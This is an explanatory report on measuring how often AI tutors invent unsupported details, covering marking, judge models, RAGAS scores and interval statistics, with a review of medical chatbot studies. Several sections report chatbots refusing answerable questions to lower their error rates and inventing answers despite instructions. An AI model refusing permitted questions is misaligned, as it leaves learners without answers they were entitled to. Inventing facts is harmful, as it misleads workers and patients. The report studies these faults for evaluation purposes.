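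> OSHA limits respirable crystalline silica to 50 µg/m³ as an 8-hour average, the same value ACGIH recommends. The 15-minute limit is 150 µg/m³. In Britain, the limit is 0.1 mg/m³. The course material does not say how often to repeat air sampling.

| Item | Label | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's limit of 50 µg/m³ over 8 hours | Supported | – | It matches the silica passage in full |
| ACGIH's value of 50 µg/m³ | Wrongly attributed | 2 | The manual gives this figure for OSHA only, and ACGIH's value is 25 |
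| 15-minute limit of 150 µg/m³ | Invented and false | 3 | Someone might approve a dusty job after one short sample |
| British limit of 0.1 mg/m³ | Invented but true | 1 | It is correct, but the learner can't check it in the manual |
| Action level of 25 µg/m³ | Omitted | 2 | An employer could miss duties that begin at this level |
| Interval for repeat sampling | Correct abstention | – | The manual doesn't give one |

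The tutor invented three of the four details it stated, so the rate for this answer is 75%. If whole answers are counted instead, this is one failure. Neither figure shows that one of the errors could put a worker at risk, so the grade has to appear beside them.

### Two markers and Cohen's kappa

A marker working alone will make mistakes that nobody notices. At the Mayo Clinic, two physicians from a pool of three classified each exchange without seeing each other's decision. They discussed any disagreement and brought in the third physician if necessary. A course team can do the same with a hygienist and an instructor. Neither should know which version of the tutor wrote the answer. The team should keep the marks given before discussion, because agreement reached afterward does not measure how clear the marking guide was.

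Suppose that two markers label 100 details:

| | Marker B: supported | Marker B: invented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marker A: supported** | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| **Marker A: invented** | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | 89 | 11 | 100 |

They agree on 90 details, which sounds good. But two people who each called about nine details in ten supported would agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

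κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.91 × 0.89 + 0.09 × 0.11, or about 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If half the details had been invented, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Rare errors therefore tend to produce a low kappa. When four physicians checked the verdicts on facts in Vladika and colleagues' test set, all four agreed in 85% of cases, yet kappa was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced labels. That is part of the reason, but the physicians disagreed in 15% of cases, while only about 3% of the facts were hallucinated or inaccurate, so they may have agreed very little about which facts were wrong. The table of counts shows agreement about errors more clearly than kappa does. In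 the example above, at least one marker called 15 details invented, and the two agreed on only five of them.

Markers may disagree most about the most important details. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) asked 31 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors, to check 30 summaries of hospital discharge letters. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36. The medication section had the most hallucinations and the least agreement. For a safety course, the marking guide should include worked examples of limits and ratings, because a missing unit or condition can change how an answer is labelled.

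### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that marks another model's answers. It receives the question, the response, the relevant passages, usually a reference answer, and the marking rules. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage at a time and asked whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all. They suggested checking whether the sentence would be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it.

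Detailed instructions help a judge model mark more accurately. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judge models in health care, describes a GPT-4o judge that scored medical answers from 0 to 3. Its average error fell from 1.20 points to 0.94 when the prompt included examples marked by experts, and to 0.62 with specific guidelines. The team seems to have refined the prompt on the same 94 cases it used to measure the improvement, so the last figure may understate the error. Collaco and colleagues avoided this problem by refining their prompt on 132 simulated questions and then leaving it unchanged for the real patients.

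Their prompt would still need a change for a curriculum-bound tutor, because it let the judge use its general medical knowledge if no guideline applied. The judge should use only the source, like the support checkers described earlier.

Using the same model as tutor and judge is also risky, because it may repeat its own mistakes when marking. The Mayo Clinic chatbot and its judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but two models can still agree because they share a weakness. Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 re-mark a sample of the sentences on which GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed, and it mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

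### RAGAS and the faithfulness score

RAGAS is a widely used set of automatic measures for systems that search documents before answering. For its faithfulness score, a judge model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The score can rank a dangerous answer well above a harmless one. A long answer about silica might make 20 claims, of which 19 correctly repeat the manual and one gives the false 15-minute limit of 150 µg/m³. That answer scores 0.95. A short answer with three supported claims and one harmless unsupported remark about the history of quarrying scores 0.75.

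A high average can also be too reassuring. In *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026) describe a tutor for the learning platform Moodle as delivering "hallucination-free education" and report faithfulness of up to 0.97. If 3% of claims were unsupported and errors were independent, 26% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. The 0.97 came from tuning the system for science and technology subjects. The best score among the three modes in which students could use the tutor was 0.92. Ostrowska and colleagues don't say how serious the unsupported claims were.

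The faithfulness score depends on what the search returned. If the search returns a British passage for a question about OSHA, an answer that copies the British limit can score 1. If the search misses the relevant passage and the model gives the right figure from memory, the claim fails even though the manual contains it. A marker counting invented details therefore has to check answers against the whole manual.

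Comparing the answer with a reference gives different information. Jain and colleagues tested their algorithm tutor on 58 questions and got an average faithfulness of 0.85 but a factual correctness of only 0.45. For factual correctness, the judge matches the claims in the response with those in an instructor-checked reference answer and calculates

2 × matched / (2 × matched + extra + missing)

A response that gives the one fact in the reference answer and adds three other true facts from the textbook scores 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. Jain and colleagues warn that the measure may therefore undervalue good answers. A tutor that invents nothing can still get a low score. A response can also get a high faithfulness score without answering the question.

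### The LEA study and its missing reference answers

*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor of the same name at Abertay University in Scotland. The researchers used RAGAS to test it with 660 questions across three courses.

| Measure | Machine learning | Data structures | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Context precision | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
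| Context recall | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Context precision measures how much of the retrieved text is relevant to the reference answer. Context recall measures how much of the reference answer the retrieved text supports. Nobody had written reference answers, so the researchers used LEA's own answers.

This makes the two measures circular. Suppose a silica tutor retrieves the British passage for a question about OSHA and answers 0.1 mg/m³. With that answer as the reference, the British passage counts as relevant and fully supports the answer, so both scores are perfect. A correct reference answer of 50 µg/m³ would have shown that the search failed. Rumble and colleagues acknowledge the problem and interpret the two scores only as measures of internal consistency. The context precision of about 0.9 is therefore not evidence that LEA found the right material.

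The flaw doesn't affect faithfulness, which is scored without a reference answer. The researchers wrote the questions from the courses' learning objectives without checking that the documents covered them. They point out that a correct answer from general knowledge would then score low "through no fault of the generation pipeline". But in a curriculum-bound tutor such an answer is a fault, because the tutor should have abstained.

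Students' impressions could not replace marking. All eight machine learning students who completed a survey rated LEA's chat answers as accurate, but nearly a third of the claims in that course's test had no support in the retrieved text.

### How well judges agree with experts

Thakur and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of human and GPT-4o marking on grounding. Assessors working for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology marked 6,742 sentences against their cited passages, and GPT-4o gave the same mark 56% of the time. The published totals give a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient. It found no support for 1,211 sentences, while the assessors found none for 2,338.

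The human marks were also imperfect. Another person re-marked a sample of the disagreements from this test, agreeing with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage.

On a separate set of topics, the assessors could see GPT-4o's mark before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The different topics may explain part of the rise, but seeing the judge's mark probably influenced the assessors. Human markers should therefore finish marking before they see the judge's marks.

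Newer judges have done better in some tests. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judge models with two people in checking whether sources supported individual claims. The judges agreed with one person on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with the other on 80.4% to 90.2%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second person had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement. The two people marked different claims, but the gap suggests that a judge's score depends a good deal on whose marks it is compared with.

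Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual answers. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, had GPT-5.4 and three people mark a university chatbot's answers about postponing exams. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average grounding mark was 1.67 from GPT-5.4 and 1.63 from the people. Yet GPT-5.4 and the people gave the same mark to only 28 of 39 answers (kappa 0.40). The three people all agreed on about 90% of the answers, so the marking task was fairly clear.

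Agreement also varied with the model behind the chatbot. For correctness, kappa was 0.14 with a compressed model and 0.46 with the full version, although the judge and its instructions stayed the same. A course team can't assume that a judge checked on one version of a tutor will be equally reliable on another.

The most useful results show separately how many errors a judge catches and how many good answers it passes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, gives enough detail to calculate both.

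| Study | What the judge marked | Bad items caught | Good items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaco and colleagues | Answers to surgical patients | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Answers to legal questions | 96.8% | 85.0% |
| Vladika and colleagues, test set | Single facts about cancer treatment | 47% | 100% |

The first two studies judged whether answers were right or wrong overall, not whether they were grounded. In the legal test, the judge was stricter than the human raters, marking 37.9% of answers incorrect compared with their 28.0%. Vladika and colleagues' checker, which ran on GPT-4o, rejected no correct facts but missed more than half of the wrong ones. It had caught 78% of wrong facts on the questions used to develop it.

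### Correcting the judge's count

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that two statisticians published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. For an invention rate, sensitivity is the share of answers with inventions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes. Then

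true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.82, or about 3.7%, which means about 37 of every 1,000 answers contain inventions. The judge flags 31 of those and 29 of the 963 clean answers, so nearly half of its 60 flags are false alarms.

Lee and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive result, so their sensitivity is this report's specificity, and vice versa. Anyone who uses their published code has to swap the two.

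The correction is unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50 is close to guessing, and the formula divides by their sum minus 1, which is 0.05. A change of one percentage point in the observed rate would change the corrected rate by 20 points.

The correction is also unstable when inventions are about as rare as false alarms, which is likely for a good tutor. If the specificity in the example were 0.99, the corrected rate would be 6.0%. At 0.95 it would be 1.3%, and at 0.93 it would be negative. A team that estimated specificity from 100 clean answers could easily be wrong by two points. Even with the Mayo Clinic judge's rates, an observed 6% would become 0.7%, and a small error in the judge's specificity would change that figure severalfold. The corrected rate therefore needs a confidence interval that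 accounts for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

The team should draw the human-marked sample at random, or weight the results to correct for uneven sampling. Suppose the team picks 50 answers that the judge flagged and 50 that it passed, so that the sample contains enough inventions. Flagged answers would then make up half of the sample but only 6% of the test. With the judge in the example, the unweighted results would wrongly suggest a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of about 67%.

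Correcting a judge may not be worthwhile when inventions are rare. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people marking the same number of answers. The judge in the example does not meet their condition, even if it marks an unlimited number of answers. The team would get a more precise estimate by having its experts mark a random sample of the tutor's answers and leaving the judge out of the calculation.

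People can mark every answer in a set of 200 questions, which takes each marker ten hours at three minutes per answer. A judge model can then check the finished marks separately, and the markers can return to the manual wherever its verdict differs from theirs.

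## Calculating the invention rate and its uncertainty

Once the marks are final, the course team has counts, such as 12 answers with an invented detail in a test of 100 questions. To report a rate, the team has to choose what to divide by and work out how much the result could vary by chance.

### Choosing the denominator

The rate per question asked is the number of answers that contain an invention divided by the number of questions in the test. The rate per question answered leaves out the abstentions. The rate per stated detail is the number of invented details divided by the total number of details in the answers.

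Suppose a test has 100 questions and the manual contains the answers to 60 of them. The tutor answers all 60, plus 10 of the other 40. The builder then changes the prompt, and the tutor now refuses half the questions it used to answer, whether or not its answers were sound.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 70 of 100 (70%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Answers with an invention, per question asked | 12 of 100 (12%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
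| Answers with an invention, per question answered | 12 of 70 (17%) | 6 of 35 (17%) |
| Invented details, per stated detail | 14 of 280 (5%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Needless abstentions, per answerable question | 0 of 60 (0%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

The change halves the rate per question asked, but the remaining answers are no more reliable than before, and learners have lost half of the answers that the manual could have given them. The first rate falls only because it depends on the answer rate:

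rate per question asked = answer rate × rate per question answered

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the same relation and states that accuracy among answered questions "must always be read together with coverage", its term for the answer rate.

A tutor can also lower its invention rate per question answered by refusing harder questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable ones. In a milder case, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced no hallucinations on a 50-question test when instructed to abstain, but needlessly declined 10% of the answerable questions. Any report of an invention rate should therefore include the answer rate and the needless abstentions.

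Refusals lower the share of responses that contain an invention, but they don't affect the share of individual items that are invented. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports both rates for software package names that models invent when they write code. The models refused or returned no usable code in 1.27% to 31.51% of cases, which lowers only the per-response rate.

Published "hallucination rates" use different denominators. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* divides by all questions, which would give 12% for the tutor before the change. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves out abstentions in one of its rates, which would give 17%. Artificial Analysis divides by the questions not answered correctly, which would give 12 of 42, or 29%. Anyone comparing a tutor with a published figure has to check the denominator first. If a team publishes its counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they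 need.

### One invention in eight questions

*Design and Evaluation of a RAG-Based Educational Assistant Grounded in Course Materials* (Borrás-Gené, 2026, preprint) describes a tutor for a Spanish vocational course on managing computer networks. The tutor ran on GPT-4o mini and received the five passages that best matched each question. The only control on when it abstained was an instruction in the prompt.

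The technical test had 30 questions. The course material fully answered 16 of them, and the tutor responded to all 16, with 13 answers rated fully correct and three partly correct. Another eight questions were deliberately outside the course material. The tutor abstained on seven of these and gave an unsupported answer to the eighth, which was about the Route feature in OpenShift, a commercial product built on the Kubernetes system for running software. The search had found related passages on Kubernetes, but they didn't support the answer. The remaining six questions belong to neither group, so the calculations below leave them out.

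One invention in the eight out-of-corpus questions is a rate of 12.5%. The rate is at least 5.9% for the 17 questions the tutor answered and at least 4.2% for all 24, because a partly correct answer may also contain an invention. The 12.5% rate is the most informative because it measures what the tutor does when the course lacks the answer.

But eight questions are very few. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If a team repeated a test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The familiar formula is

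p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. For one in eight it gives −10% to 35%, and a rate can't be negative. For zero in eight it gives exactly 0% to 0%, as if eight clean answers had settled the matter.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For one in eight, this is (0.365 ± 0.332) / 1.480, or about 2% to 47%.

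The test shows that the tutor can abstain and that a related passage can lead it to invent an answer despite its instruction. It doesn't show that inventions are rare, because a tutor that invents an answer to one such question in 40 and a tutor that does so for nearly half could both produce this result. The test also couldn't show that a rival was better, because a rival with no inventions in eight questions would have a Wilson interval of 0% to 32%, which overlaps most of this tutor's interval. For the 13 fully correct answers out of 16, the interval is 57% to 93%.

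These intervals account only for chance in which questions the test included, not for mistakes in marking. The paper's first author rated the answers, which is a weaker check than using two markers with no stake in the system. If that author missed an invention in one of the three partly correct answers, the number of inventions would double.

Statisticians disagree about how much the choice of formula matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated smaller tests and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is the better choice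 for a course test, because such a test rarely has thousands of questions and the invention rate should be close to zero, where the CLT formula is least accurate.

### When the test finds no inventions

Suppose that the tutor answers 100 questions without an invention. If its true rate is r, the chance of this happening is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. At a rate of 3%, the chance is still about 5%, so the test can't comfortably rule out 3%. Solving the same equation for n questions gives the rule of three:

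highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that a trial did not detect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. A team needs to ask about 300 questions and find no inventions to show that the rate is below 1%. The 50-question test that found no hallucinations is still consistent with a rate of up to 6%, or higher if only its unanswerable questions count.

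For smaller groups, the team should use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten clean answers to questions with false premises are consistent with a rate of up to 26%. For 100 clean answers, the Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 3.7%, compared with 3% from the rule of three, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end rather than 5% at one end.

The number 3 also applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* mentions a more general formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 460 clean answers, which may be worth the effort for drug doses.

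Finding one invention in 300 questions, rather than none, raises the highest plausible rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To get back below 1%, the team would need to ask about 475 questions in total with no second invention. It should decide before the test how many inventions it will allow and how many questions it will ask, because adding questions until the figure looks good gives it several chances to pass.

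*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they trust a count of zero. The same applies to marking the tutor's answers. If the markers miss one invention in five and find none in 100 answers, the invention rate could still be as high as about 3.75%.

### Rewordings and repeated runs

A team that needs 300 answers might write 60 questions and ask each in five wordings. This takes less work than writing 300 questions, but it gives much less information. If the manual lacks the British silica limit and the tutor invents one in response to the first wording, it will probably do so for the other four.

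Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, deals with the same problem in cattle, since cows from one herd tend to resemble each other. The correction is the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of versions of each question, and ρ is the correlation between their results. It is 0 if the versions succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always get the same mark. Dividing the number of answers by D gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. For 60 questions in five versions each:

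| Correlation | Design effect | 300 answers are worth | Highest plausible rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 questions | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 167 questions | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 88 questions | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5 | 60 questions | 5.0% |

With a correlation of 0.6, a team that reported a rate below 1% would have shown only that it was below about 3.4%. The team can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every answer gets the same mark. It is therefore safer to use the 60 questions as the sample size and report a limit of 5%.

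A design effect of 3.4 makes an interval √3.4, or about 1.8, times as wide. Effects of this size occur in real benchmarks. Miller analysed a mathematics test of 250 questions, each given in ten languages. The correct standard error, which determines the width of the interval, was 1.9 times the ordinary one. For a test with many questions about each reading passage, it was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

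Repeated runs of the same wording have the same problem. They are still worth doing, because a tutor that invents a limit in one run out of five will pass a single run 80% of the time. But extra runs reduce only the randomness within each question, so they can't make up for having too few questions. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

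Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to make the test answers vary less, because doing so changes the model's behaviour. A tutor should be tested with the settings that learners will use.

If each question has several versions or runs, the team can calculate the share of its answers that contain an invention, then average these shares across questions. To estimate the uncertainty, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* redraws whole questions at random, with all their rewordings, and measures how much the result varies. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, though, redrawing individual results gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and so did Miller's correction for related questions. Only a Bayesian model that modelled the groups explicitly was accurate at every test size, and their paper includes the code.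 Questions about different facts can also form a group. For example, if five questions depend on one table and the search misses it, all five may fail.

### Comparing two versions of the tutor

When a builder changes the prompt or the model, both versions should answer the same questions. Some questions are harder than others, and using the same set stops this from affecting the comparison. Suppose that an old and a new version each answer 200 questions once:

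| | New version: no invention | New version: invention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version: no invention** | 190 | 1 | 191 |
| **Old version: invention** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total** | 197 | 3 | 200 |

The rate falls from 4.5% to 1.5%. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain this and uses only the eight questions on which the versions differ. If neither version were better, each of the eight would be like a coin toss. The usual formula divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

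z = (7 − 1) / √(7 + 1) = 2.12

This gives a p-value of 0.034, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.4% of the time if the versions were equally good. Counting the coin-toss outcomes exactly gives 18 / 256, or 0.070. Only the first is below the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study with the same seven-to-one split and recommend a compromise called the mid-p test. It counts only half the probability of the observed split, which here gives 10 / 256, or 0.039. The mid-p test's false alarm rate was at most 5% in all 9,595 situations they examined. The exact test's rate averaged only about 2%, so it is stricter than necessary and misses real improvements.

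If the builder ignored the pairing and compared nine in 200 with three in 200 as separate samples, the p-value would be about 0.08, so pairing makes better use of the same answers. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the improvement. A rough 95% interval for the fall in the invention rate runs from 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points, so the true benefit could be very small.

The builder should run the same test on needless abstentions, since the new version may have avoided seven inventions by refusing 30 good questions. Testing many versions also makes chance differences more likely to pass as real ones. If a builder compares 20 useless changes with the original at the 0.05 level, one will look significant on average. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* made ten comparisons among its models and used a stricter standard for each to allow for this. Even an unchanged system can appear to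 improve from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### Matching the rate to real use

To estimate the rate in use from a set weighted towards difficult questions, such as the 200 described earlier, the team calculates a rate for each type of question, multiplies it by that type's share of real questions and adds the results. Suppose that the test went as follows:

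| Type of question | In the test | With inventions | Rate | Share of real questions | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manual answers it | 95 | 2 | 2.1% | 85% | 1.8% |
| The manual doesn't cover it | 80 | 8 | 10.0% | 10% | 1.0% |
| It needs a partial answer or more information | 25 | 2 | 8.0% | 5% | 0.4% |
| **Total** | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 100% | 3.2% |

The test rate is 6%, but the expected rate in use is 3.2%. Ordinary questions have the lowest rate, but they contribute more than half of the 3.2% because learners ask so many of them. They also account for about nine-tenths of the variance in the weighted rate. A team that wants a precise figure for everyday use should therefore add ordinary questions to the test, though difficult ones are better for finding faults.

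The shares should come from real questions, taken from a pilot or old emails to the instructor and sorted by type, because guesses can be badly wrong. In the Spanish course, 10 of the 19 students agreed that the tutor sometimes couldn't answer because it was restricted to the syllabus, so questions outside the material may be common. If such questions made up 30% of real questions in the example and ordinary ones 65%, the weighted rate would rise to 4.8%. Before a course opens, the team could calculate the rate for two or three plausible mixes.

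A weighted rate can also hide a serious problem. If 1% of questions concern emergency equipment and the tutor invents answers to half of them, those inventions add only half a percentage point to the weighted rate, so it can't replace the separate results for each question type.

### Planning the number of questions

To estimate a rate to within a margin e, the team needs roughly

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / e²

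independent questions, where r is the rate it expects. For an expected rate of 3% and a margin of two percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0291 / 0.0004, or about 280. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The team should plan for a slightly higher rate than it expects, because the required number rises with r over this range.

If the team uses several versions of each question, it has to multiply the number of answers by the design effect. With five versions and a correlation of 0.6, it would need about 950 answers instead of 280, from 190 different questions. The team would write 90 fewer questions but mark 670 more answers.

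Miller gives a formula for comparing two versions, based on how much the difference between their scores varies from question to question. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. A tutor test can use fewer questions when inventions are rare, because the two versions then get the same mark on nearly every question. If they differ on 4% of questions, as in the example above, about 340 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall, while 200 give only about a 57% chance.

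| Aim, at 95% confidence | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| Show a rate below 3%, with no inventions | 100 |
| Show a rate below 1%, with no inventions | 300 |
| Show a rate below 1%, with one invention allowed | 475 |
| Estimate a rate near 3% to within two points | 280 |
| Estimate a rate near 3% to within one point | 1,120 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.5% to 1.5% | 340 |

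These numbers apply separately to each type of question the team wants to make a claim about. The 200-question set has 80 questions that the manual doesn't cover, so even if the tutor invents nothing on them, its invention rate for such questions could still be as high as 3.75%. To show a rate below 1%, the team would have to write about 220 more and confirm that the manual doesn't answer them. At three minutes per answer, marking the extra responses would take each marker another 11 hours.

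## What published tests have found

Few published tests include enough questions to show an invention rate below 1%. Most of the tests come from medicine. The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* included 18 studies of retrieval and found it to be the most widely studied way to reduce hallucinations in that field. Retrieval usually helps in these tests, but many of them include no questions that the source can't answer, so they show less about how a system handles those.

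### Six cancer chatbots

A Japanese test comes close to the design recommended earlier, with half its questions outside the approved source. That source was the Cancer Information Service (CIS), a public website run by Japan's National Cancer Center. For *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao built six chatbots, three on GPT-4 and three on GPT-3.5. For each model, one chatbot searched a copy of the website, one used Google's top results, and one had no source.

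The researchers gave all six chatbots the same 62 questions in Japanese. The website covered 31 of them. The other 31 came from posts on a public question-and-answer site, and the researchers confirmed CIS had nothing on them. One of these was about which hospital to choose for bile duct cancer in a particular district of Sapporo. Each question came with an instruction to admit not knowing instead of making up an answer.

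An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a nonexistent name or event, an error, or a claim without medical evidence. Ratings also took possible harm into account, so a statement that sugar "may potentially" make cancer grow counted despite the hedge, while a cautious remark about exercise was rated "unclear". When asked about the Sapporo hospital, both chatbots without a source recommended three hospitals, including one under a name that doesn't exist.

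| Source and model | Answered, covered by CIS | Answered, not covered | Answers with hallucinations | Rate per question asked | Rate per question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS, GPT-4 | 22 of 31 | 0 of 31 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| CIS, GPT-3.5 | 30 of 31 | 0 of 31 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 of 31 | 16 of 31 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 of 31 | 22 of 31 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
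| None, GPT-4 | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

Both CIS chatbots declined all 31 questions that the website didn't cover. Of the questions it did cover, GPT-4 declined nine and GPT-3.5 declined one. None of GPT-4's 22 answers contained a hallucination, but that result is consistent with a true hallucination rate of up to about 13%. If GPT-4 hallucinated in 7% of answers, as GPT-3.5 did, it would still have had about a 22% chance of giving 22 answers without an error. The evidence that GPT-4 declined more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that its answers were more reliable.

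On the questions that CIS didn't cover, web search made GPT-4 decline more often but did not make its answers more reliable. GPT-4 with Google hallucinated in six answers, which is 19% of the 31 questions but 37.5% of the 16 it answered. With no source, it hallucinated in 11 of 31 answers, or 35%. GPT-3.5 hallucinated in half of its answers with Google and about a third without it. The numbers are small, and the Wilson interval for six in 16 runs from about 18% to 61%. The chatbots also declined some questions, so the ones they answered may have been harder or easier than the rest.

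The paper's summary is easy to misread for the same reason. It gives hallucination rates of 2% for CIS, 18% for Google and 39% for no source in a table labelled as covering the 256 questions that received an answer, but those are percentages of all questions asked. As percentages of answers, the rates are 4%, 28% and 39%.

Nishisako and colleagues suspect that some of Google's results contained misinformation, though they didn't check the pages. When a chatbot recommended a mushroom as effective against cancer, it may have been accurately repeating a false claim from a website.

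The marking measured whether answers were medically sound, not whether the source supported them. If GPT-4 added a correct fact from memory, the answer still passed, so zero hallucinations doesn't mean every detail came from the source. The paper is also inconsistent. Its abstract says two clinicians independently reviewed every answer, but its limitations section describes a single reviewer. The results section reports 72 hallucinations, while the limitations section reports 76. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the overall pattern.

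The researchers wrote the covered questions from the website's own text and the uncovered ones from public posts, so the two groups may have looked quite different. A silica course whose covered and uncovered questions were closely matched would probably be a harder test.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are old models, but the test's design is still worth copying. The researchers asked every chatbot the same questions, knew which answers were missing from the website, and published the refusals as well as the errors.

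### Gaps in a hospital's document

A second medical test shows more directly what happens when a document has gaps. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4o with patients awaiting hip replacements at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Twelve patients questioned the ordinary chatbot. Another 12 used a version that could retrieve text from the hospital's own document on the operation and was told to use only that document. A physician typed in the questions, read out the answers and corrected any errors before the session ended.

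The physicians found hallucinations in 15 of 39 answers without retrieval (38%) and in five of 52 with it (10%). Four of those five concerned matters that the document didn't cover, where the model invented an answer despite being told to use only the document. The paper doesn't give the number of questions that fell outside the document, so the rate of invented answers to such questions is unknown. The hospital later used these errors to improve the document.

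Donner and colleagues also graded each hallucination as mild, moderate or alarming. One of the 15 hallucinations without retrieval was alarming, compared with two of the five with it. One example of an alarming answer recommended an X-ray after doctors had put a dislocated hip back in place, but the X-ray must be taken before that to rule out a fracture. Alarming errors made up 2.6% of all answers without retrieval and 3.8% with it. Three errors are far too few to show that retrieval made serious mistakes more common, but the results give no sign that it made them rarer.

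The fall from 38% to 10% is also an unreliable measure of retrieval's benefit, because each group had different patients with different questions, and the researchers filled the groups in order of enrolment instead of at random. Answers averaged 283 words without retrieval and 91 with it. That works out at about 1.4 faulty answers per 1,000 words without retrieval and 1.1 with it, so much of the improvement may have come from the answers being shorter. Patients still benefit from short answers with fewer errors, but a builder could get some of that benefit by asking the model to be brief.

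Retrieval also seemed to make the answers more consistent. Without it, the chatbot gave the expected hospital stay as 3–7 days one time and 5–10 days another. With it, the chatbot kept to the document's figure of 4–7 days. The researchers didn't test this systematically.

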